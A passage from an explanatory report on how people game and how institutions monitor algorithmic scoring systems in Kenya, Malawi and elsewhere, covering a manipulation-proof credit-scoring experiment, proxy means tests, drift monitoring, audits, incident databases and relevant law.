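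How well a feature predicts is a poor guide to how hard it is to fake. Average battery level was among the most predictive features and also among the easiest to change. Faking was twice as easy for people at the 90th percentile of ability to game the system as for those at the 10th.

### What did disclosure cost?

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. It classified people using either a robust rule or a standard one fitted with LASSO. Some participants knew only the target. Others saw the exact formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what each change in behaviour would earn. The study's AEA RCT Registry entry shows that the researchers planned both comparisons in advance.

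The income rules changed much as in the two-feature example. LASSO subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent and added 0.625 for every call made. The robust rule subtracted 0.107 and added 0.542, so the weight on texts fell by 73% and the weight on calls by 13%. (It also subtracted a little for evening texts.)

The next table gives the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all eight targets.

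| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew only the target | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's by 11%. Björkegren and colleagues report 9.3% for the robust rule because they compare its error when public with the standard rule's error when secret. When both rules were public, the robust rule had the lower error, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

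The figures have changed between versions of the paper. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight gave 23% and about 8% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). The 2025 margins of error, about 12 points either way for the standard rule and 8 for the robust one, cover all of these figures. The claim has also become narrower. In 2023 they wrote that their approach beat standard machine learning, and in 2025 that linear robust rules beat standard linear models such as LASSO. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because the field test compared their approach only with LASSO, and many lenders use tree-based methods such as XGBoost.

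Even 23% may not be typical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they chose targets partly because the two rules differed enough for them, a criterion missing from their original plan. They warn that this tends to favour targets that are sensitive to manipulation. Four of the eight targets were measures of calling, texting or phone contacts, which a rule can hardly predict without relying on behaviours that are easy to fake.

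Income is the target closest to what a lender or an aid programme wants to know. For income, disclosing the standard rule raised the error by only about 4%, well within the margin of error. This is not very reassuring, because the rule had little accuracy to lose. The phone data explained under 3% of the variation in income, and paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate.

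The model of behaviour also overestimated how much disclosure would harm the standard rule. It predicted that the rule's error would more than double, from $3.66 to $7.78, but the actual rise was about a fifth as large. Its prediction for the robust rule, a 9.8% loss in performance, was nearly right. A lender relying on the model would have been far too pessimistic about publishing its existing formula.

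Each rule lasted only a week, though. Real borrowers have months to share what they learn and may find tricks that nobody discovers in a week.

Most lenders won't run an experiment like this, but they may be able to guess the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, how Kenyans would respond to rewards for various behaviours. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. In a simulation, a rule for income built on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference and the measured costs helped very little.

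### Lenders' defences in Nairobi

A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had learned to raise their limits by using their accounts more often. In response, the bank capped how much this could help them. It now bases 85% of the final score on credit bureau data and 15% on its own score, so a customer who inflates the bank's own score by 40 points adds only 6 to the final score. The bank also checks what each customer can afford, and might lend 1,000 shillings to someone it judges able to manage 1,500.

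Like the robust rule, this gives more weight to a record that is harder to fake, but many traders don't have that record. A draft report for the World Bank, seen by Mwesigwa and colleagues, found only 40% of Kenya's micro, small and medium-sized businesses in traditional bureau data. Unless the bank treats an empty file separately, an honest trader without a bureau record is penalised because other customers game the system. Bureau records can also be manipulated. Some borrowers repay one digital loan by taking out another elsewhere, which keeps their record with the first lender clean.

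Lenders also look for fraud directly. The start-up Moonshot checks for many applications from one handset, which can also flag families who share a phone. Some people change SIM cards to escape a debt, but others do so because they lost a phone or found a cheaper network. Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that as lenders design against cheating, they come to treat ordinary practices as suspicious and gain more grounds for surveillance.

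Even an accurate check can flag more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 applicants are fraudsters who never repay, and a check catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 65 people, and 49 of them, about three-quarters, are honest.

The lender may have little reason to mind refusing honest applicants. On the terms Akinyi's lender offers, refusing the 16 fraudsters saves 160,000 shillings. If honest applicants default 5% of the time, refusing 49 of them costs the lender only about 22,000 shillings in lost profit, roughly a seventh of what it saves. Those 49 people lose access to credit and may never learn why. Asking flagged applicants for one more proof of identity would keep most of the savings and turn away fewer honest people.

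### Hiding a television, borrowing a child

Faking phone data takes some effort because someone has to produce the texts, while a household facing a proxy means test may only need to give a false answer. For the illustrative family in Murang'a, owning a radio adds about 34 shillings to the monthly premium. Selling the radio to save that much makes little sense, but the family could save the same amount by leaving it off the form, unless someone checks.

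Björkegren and colleagues summarise two studies of such tests in the 2020 version of their paper. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In a village of 100 households with 25 televisions, four would go unreported. This would add little error to a formula that already misclassifies over a third of poor households. Banerjee and colleagues evidently also thought the overall harm was small, since they called their paper *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*.

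The problem was much worse in Colombia. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people moving or hiding their assets, and of families borrowing and lending children, presumably to look larger and therefore poorer.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. They may differ because an Indonesian family could only guess how much a television counted, and could change only its own answers. An official who knows the formula can work out which answers put a household below the cutoff, and can do this for many households at once. If so, officials who know the formula are a greater risk than households that know it, and rechecking a random sample of homes would be a better defence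 than keeping the formula from the public.

Officials can also undermine the usual remedy for a weak test, which is to collect more information about each household. A 2013 study by Niehaus and others, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that extra poverty indicators can make targeting worse when officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

### When adaptation is harmless or useful

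If every trader in the earlier example could fake equally well, all their limits would rise by 4,250 shillings. The lender could subtract that amount from each limit and decide as accurately as before. But the traders would be worse off, because under the cost formula each would have spent effort worth 2,125 shillings on faking and ended up with the limit she started with.

Manipulation can even add information. If traders with many loyal customers can get people to pay by phone more easily than struggling traders can, a reward for phone payments separates the two groups better than their original habits did. The robust method can give more weight to such a behaviour if the people in the training data who change it easily are the ones the lender wants.

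Learning how the system decides does the most good when the behavior it rewards also improves the outcome it predicts. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that gets students to study. Saving to qualify for a larger loan may work the same way, because a borrower with savings can repay even after a bad week. But if she borrows the money from a cousin for the day the lender checks, her balance looks the same and she is no more likely to repay. A lender could distinguish the two by rewarding a balance held for months, which is harder to maintain with borrowed money.

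Features like this aren't always the best predictors, so a lender that used only them might get less accurate scores. That could be worth it where the alternative is rewarding people for sending pointless texts.

### Secrecy or explanation?

Most lenders respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret and retraining their models. In the Kenyan experiment, secrecy worked fairly well for a week. When participants knew only the target, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they had the formula. People told to look like high earners tended to send more texts, which lowered their reward, though the increase in texts could be due to chance.

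Secrecy is less effective against people with time or money. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards only had to watch which applications succeeded. Journalists estimated the weights that Kenya's health insurer had withheld, but the elderly Murang'a couple, without such help, couldn't see what had raised their bill.

Some laws require more openness. Björkegren and colleagues point to European data protection rules, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. The experiment can't show how much an ordinary explanation would worsen the system's decisions, because it tested a far more detailed one that gave people every weight and a calculator for trying out changes. Vaguer information should normally tempt fewer people to game the system, so its decisions would probably suffer less.

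How much a lender or government can safely reveal also depends on the feature. Publishing the weight on a concrete floor carries little risk if an inspector can see the floor, but publishing the weight on outgoing texts gives people a reason to send more of them.

Applicants often need to know which records counted against them more than they need to know how much weight each record carries. If the lender tells Akinyi that it refused her because of an unpaid loan under her phone number, she can point out that the loan dates from before she bought the SIM card. Someone trying to game the system would learn from the same explanation only that unpaid loans count against applicants, which borrowers already know.

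## Why do distant developers discover failures late?

Akinyi knows when she bought her SIM card, but the people who built her lender's scoring model don't. They will find out only if she complains and the lender's staff see why the date matters and tell them.

Developers can be distant from users by living in another country or working in another language. Farmer.Chat translates farmers' questions into English, so a question with a mistranslated pest name can look sensible to a developer who reads only the English.

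Contracts also distance developers from the systems they work on. IDinsight diagnosed faults in Kenya's means test and delivered code for a revised version to the health ministry, but Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports that implementing it was up to Safaricom and the staff of the Social Health Authority (SHA). IDinsight had no contract to keep checking for faults.

Finally, developers may have no contact with the people a system affects. Almost any Malawian farmer could have told African Risk Capacity (ARC) what kind of maize the village was planting. Reeves lists the fact that rural communities were not involved in setting up the model as one of its critical failures.

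Physical distance explains less than one might expect. A Kenyan agency runs Kenya's means test, and Gojek's maps missed alleys in its home city. Moonshot, a Nairobi start-up, misjudged borrowers in its own city, though it soon learned of the mistake from their repayments. ARC measured Malawi's rain well enough by satellite. These cases are too few to show how much physical distance matters for a team that measures outcomes properly.

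### Faults that take years to appear

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, studied "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes larger problems later. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners, of whom 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East or West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and that some cascades took two to three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use.

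One Indian team's traffic model stopped detecting violations when a camera moved slightly. Another team predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers told them the locations were wrong. Most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data. The patrollers could have pointed this out at the start, but the developers worked closely with them only after deployment.

Eight of the 14 practitioners working on Africa described cascades caused by conflicting incentives between developers and their partners, compared with two of the 16 working on the United States. Poor documentation between organisations affected five of those working on Africa and two of those working on the United States. This fits the idea that splitting work between organisations delays discovery, but the numbers are tiny and self-reported. The 92% counts people who could recall a cascade, so it doesn't measure how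 many projects had one.

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found similar problems in richer industries. It draws on interviews between April and June 2026 with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them in the car and telecom industries. Different teams owned the data, the model and the checks, but nobody owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

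Some engineers used a trained model to find errors in its own training labels, which is circular because the model has the same blind spots as the labels. Togo's phone-based poverty model has a related weakness, because its developers used a proxy means test both to train and to evaluate it.

### What can input checks detect?

The cheapest way to monitor a model is to compare its recent inputs with its training data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If a group made up a share *p* of the training data and makes up a share *q* of recent applicants, then

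PSI = sum over all groups of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*).

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for raising an alarm. Akinyi's lender trained its model in Kisumu, where 80% of applicants had steady incomes. In the lakeside town only 30% do, so the index is

(0.3 − 0.8) × ln(0.3/0.8) + (0.7 − 0.2) × ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.12,

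more than five times the threshold. Yet the lender still makes money on its loans there. In Kisumu, after the wholesalers stop giving credit, it loses money, but the mix of applicants hasn't changed, so the index is exactly zero.

Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans from the American lender LendingClub, using four measures based on the model's inputs, scores and confidence. None of the measures changed when only the loan outcomes were altered. The same would happen with Kenyan loans, because none of these measures uses outcomes.

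Statistical tests for changes in the data can also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Input checks are still useful because they can reveal a change in the format of a phone company's messages the day it happens. But developers also need to measure some outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* cites proofs that, without labels or further assumptions, nobody can predict with certainty that a model has deteriorated.

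One compromise is to use an early outcome in place of the final one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of using hospital readmissions within 30 days as a proxy for those within 90. A lender could similarly track borrowers who are a week late. It would still need to follow some of them until their loans end, because the link between being late and defaulting can change too.

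### How long does the truth take to arrive?

| What the system predicts | When the outcome is known | Whose outcome is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a 30-day loan | After 120 days, if default means 90 days overdue | Refused applicants |
| A maize harvest | After three to five months of growth, plus a field survey | Farmers outside the survey |
| A delivery time | When the driver arrives | Customers whose orders were cancelled |
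| A household's consumption | At the next full survey, about every seven years in low-income countries | People in places the survey hardly reaches |

Longer loans take longer to judge. In consumer credit generally, lenders wait 12 to 36 months for the loan to mature, according to Solozobov.

Developers may discover a failure late even when some outcomes arrive quickly. A delivery company learns within the hour how long a trip took, but it won't learn the outcomes in the last column however long it waits.

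### How many households does a check need?

Suppose a government wants to know whether its proxy means test has got worse, so it surveys one random sample of households at the start and another after three years. In the six-country study by Aiken and colleagues, the average test started with an exclusion error of 37%, which rose by 1.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, the error would be 42.1% after three years.

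It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of poor households needed in each survey is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.421 × 0.579) / (0.421 − 0.37)² ≈ 1,440.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 30% of households are poor, each survey has to reach about 4,800 households to find that many poor ones.

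| Rise in exclusion error | Poor households per survey | All households per survey |
|---|---|---|
| 37% to 38.7% (one year of ageing) | 12,800 | 42,600 |
| 37% to 42.1% (three years of ageing) | 1,440 | 4,800 |
| 37% to 47% (a sudden shock) | 380 | 1,260 |

A modest yearly survey could therefore detect a severe shock but would usually miss ordinary ageing. Two surveys of 17,000 households each, the size of Kenya's 2021 survey, could detect a rise of about 2.7 points.

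Real surveys usually need more households than this, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbours who resemble one another. Surveying the same households both times would reduce the number needed, because it would remove some of the random variation between the two samples.

Lenders have an easier task. Akinyi's lender could detect a rise in defaults from 5% to 15% among Kisumu's steady traders with only about 140 completed loans from before the change and 140 from after it. A busy lender might make 140 loans in a morning but would still have to wait four months to see whether borrowers repaid them.

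### Who noticed the failures in Malawi and Kenya?

| | Malawi's drought insurance | Kenya's means test |
|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | May 2016, after the harvest failed | September 2024, days before the launch |
| Who gave it | A committee of government and UN agencies | Consultants hired to evaluate the model |
| Public explanation of the error | November 2016, from the insurer | May 2026, from journalists |
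| Response | Payout announced in November 2016 and paid in January 2017 | Promises to refine the test, which was still in use in November 2026 |

In Malawi, the government had its own count of hungry people to compare with the model's. African Risk Capacity acknowledges that the gap between the two counts prompted its investigation.

Malawi was also a paying customer and had allies. Reeves describes journalists and civil society groups pressing the government from about May. Sources told ActionAid that the World Bank urged ARC to pay in order to protect the reputation of climate insurance. Even so, the correction took six months and the payment another two. In early November the German government, one of ARC's main funders, was still publicly insisting that there should be no precedent for negotiating payouts after a season.

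IDinsight warned of Kenya's failure before the launch, so it was not discovered late. The consultants also recommended giving people a way to contest the test's predictions. One of Africa Uncensored's sources said the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also cautioned that the test would handle irregular earnings poorly. Another said that some health ministry staff had resisted the test, but that pressure to proceed came from "a very high place". These sources are anonymous, but the consultants' report supports their main claim that officials knew of the problem.

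The public took much longer to find out. According to Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored asked SHA for the formula in August 2025. SHA disclosed its list of variables that November, after the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. The journalists published their results in May 2026, 19 months after the launch.

Meanwhile, people complained online, and MPs said the system wasn't working. Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* reports that the deputy president promised to review the test.

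Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports that SHA will refine the test as registration and implementation produce more household data. But the registration form records details such as roofs and radios and omits what a family consumes. Even ten million more forms would therefore show how Kenya's mix of households differs from the 2021 survey, but not whether the estimates are right.

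The headline figures have a similar weakness, since even an accurate, up-to-the-minute count of registrations doesn't measure whether people can afford their premiums. In November 2026, President Ruto said 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with SHA. A spokesperson told Africa Check that the number came from a "realtime dashboard with limited access", according to an article on allAfrica.

### Who doesn't complain?

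David Khaoya, one of the test's early designers, defended overcharging some poor households partly by arguing that they could appeal. But 93% of rural informal workers in a western Kenya study knew of no way to complain to the previous insurer, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's summary, *Improving Citizen Engagement in Health Insurance* (2024). Those who knew of one mostly visited a branch office, which was expensive for poor households, and people who tried the phone lines had trouble getting through. Some members found complaining so complicated that they stopped paying for insurance.

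If awareness were no better today, only 70 of every 1,000 overcharged households would know they could appeal. Awareness may well be better, since Nairobi Leo quotes SHA's plans for assisted appeal channels and shorter reviews. But people who know about the appeal line can still be rejected without a reason, as Florence Atieno was in Nairobi.

Even a good complaint line collects a biased sample, since people whose bills are too low have no reason to call. Jakarta's drivers often solve problems in their own WhatsApp groups, so the company may never hear about those problems. Complaints could fall because a system has improved or because people have given up. To find out which, SHA could interview a random sample of households that never appealed.

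### Few audits, and fewer published ones

Independent auditors could look for people who don't complain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa.

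The paper comes from Eticas, which carries out such audits and argues for more funding for them, so it has an interest in showing a shortage. The paper's definition of an audit also excludes journalism, so the reconstruction of Kenya's means test doesn't count, although it tested the model's behaviour more thoroughly than many official reviews do.

Auditors often can't get access to the systems they want to examine. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records across databases in the Indian state of Telangana, but couldn't examine it. Amnesty had to publish its method and human rights findings instead.

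Even a completed audit may remain secret. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The system's reported AUC was 0.94, but at the threshold for raising an alert it missed about a quarter of the children who later entered a programme that separated them from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included no one of those ages. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. Similarly, IDinsight's warning about Kenya became public only because journalists obtained it.

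Eticas has also carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. One covered a platform that uses a language model to advise farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The developers had checked its answers carefully but had no plan for AI-specific incidents. Eticas also asked who is responsible for correcting wrong advice when different organisations supply the data, the model and the service, an arrangement that may leave a farmer who loses a crop with no obvious person to tell.

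Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. This has worked before, since a funder prompted the child-welfare audit and Britain paid for published evaluations of ARC. But the ARC evaluators had to recommend twice that the drought model be reviewed externally. A funder that wants faults corrected would probably also have to make later payments depend on the response to the evaluation.

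### What do incident databases miss?

Public databases of AI incidents are supposed to help developers learn from failures elsewhere. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four steps needed for an incident to enter such a database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, report it, and do so where the database will pick it up.

The losses multiply. Suppose people detect half of all wrongly refused loans, blame the scoring model for a fifth of those, report 30% of the ones they blame on it, and a database picks up a tenth of the reports. Then

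0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3%

of the refusals appear in the database. An American chatbot that says something shocking might pass each step with a probability of 90%, which gives it a 66% chance of inclusion.

Existing incident databases are biased toward a few countries and English-language sources. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60% of the incidents in one of the main databases, AIAAIC. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that another, the AI Incident Database, relies almost entirely on English-language media, and that a single contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) still lists missing incidents and too much attention to large English-speaking companies among its limitations.

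Simple systems probably do worst at the second step. Few people would describe Malawi's crop formula as AI, and a trader who can't get a loan may blame the lender, the credit bureau or bad luck. An empty entry for a country is therefore almost no evidence of how well its systems work.

### What does the law require?

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell them so, and they can ask for it to be reconsidered. The central bank's 2022 rules required digital lenders to have a licence and banned them from using threats or a borrower's phone contacts to collect debts. In 2023 the data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two lending apps, nearly 3 million shillings over threatening messages to people whose details it had obtained from others.

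An Artificial Intelligence Bill followed in 2026. Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must remain accountable for the outcomes of automated lending and insurance decisions. That principle would matter most where contracts divide responsibility, as they did for Kenya's means test.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 also gives people rights over fully automated decisions. In 2021, the country's technology agency fined Soko Lending 10 million naira for privacy violations that included messaging borrowers' contacts.

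India had no comprehensive AI law in September 2025 and no clear plan for one, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025). The paper recommends adding incident reporting to the rules for individual industries. India's financial rules address harmful loans more directly. Under the Reserve Bank of India's 2022 microfinance rules, lenders must assess a household's income and cap its total loan repayments at half of that income. In October 2024 the Reserve Bank ordered four lenders to stop making new loans, mainly because they charged excessive interest, but also because some hadn't assessed household income properly.

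A lender that predicts only repayment would break the Indian rule even if its predictions were perfect. But where nobody records income, a lender has to estimate it, and can appear to comply while overestimating what poor households earn.

Kenya and Nigeria fined lenders for how they treated people and their data, not for inaccurate models. A government could start by requiring accuracy checks of its own systems. Kenya's statistics bureau already runs household surveys, and the journalists have published their code, so SHA could calculate and publish its exclusion error after each new survey at little extra cost.
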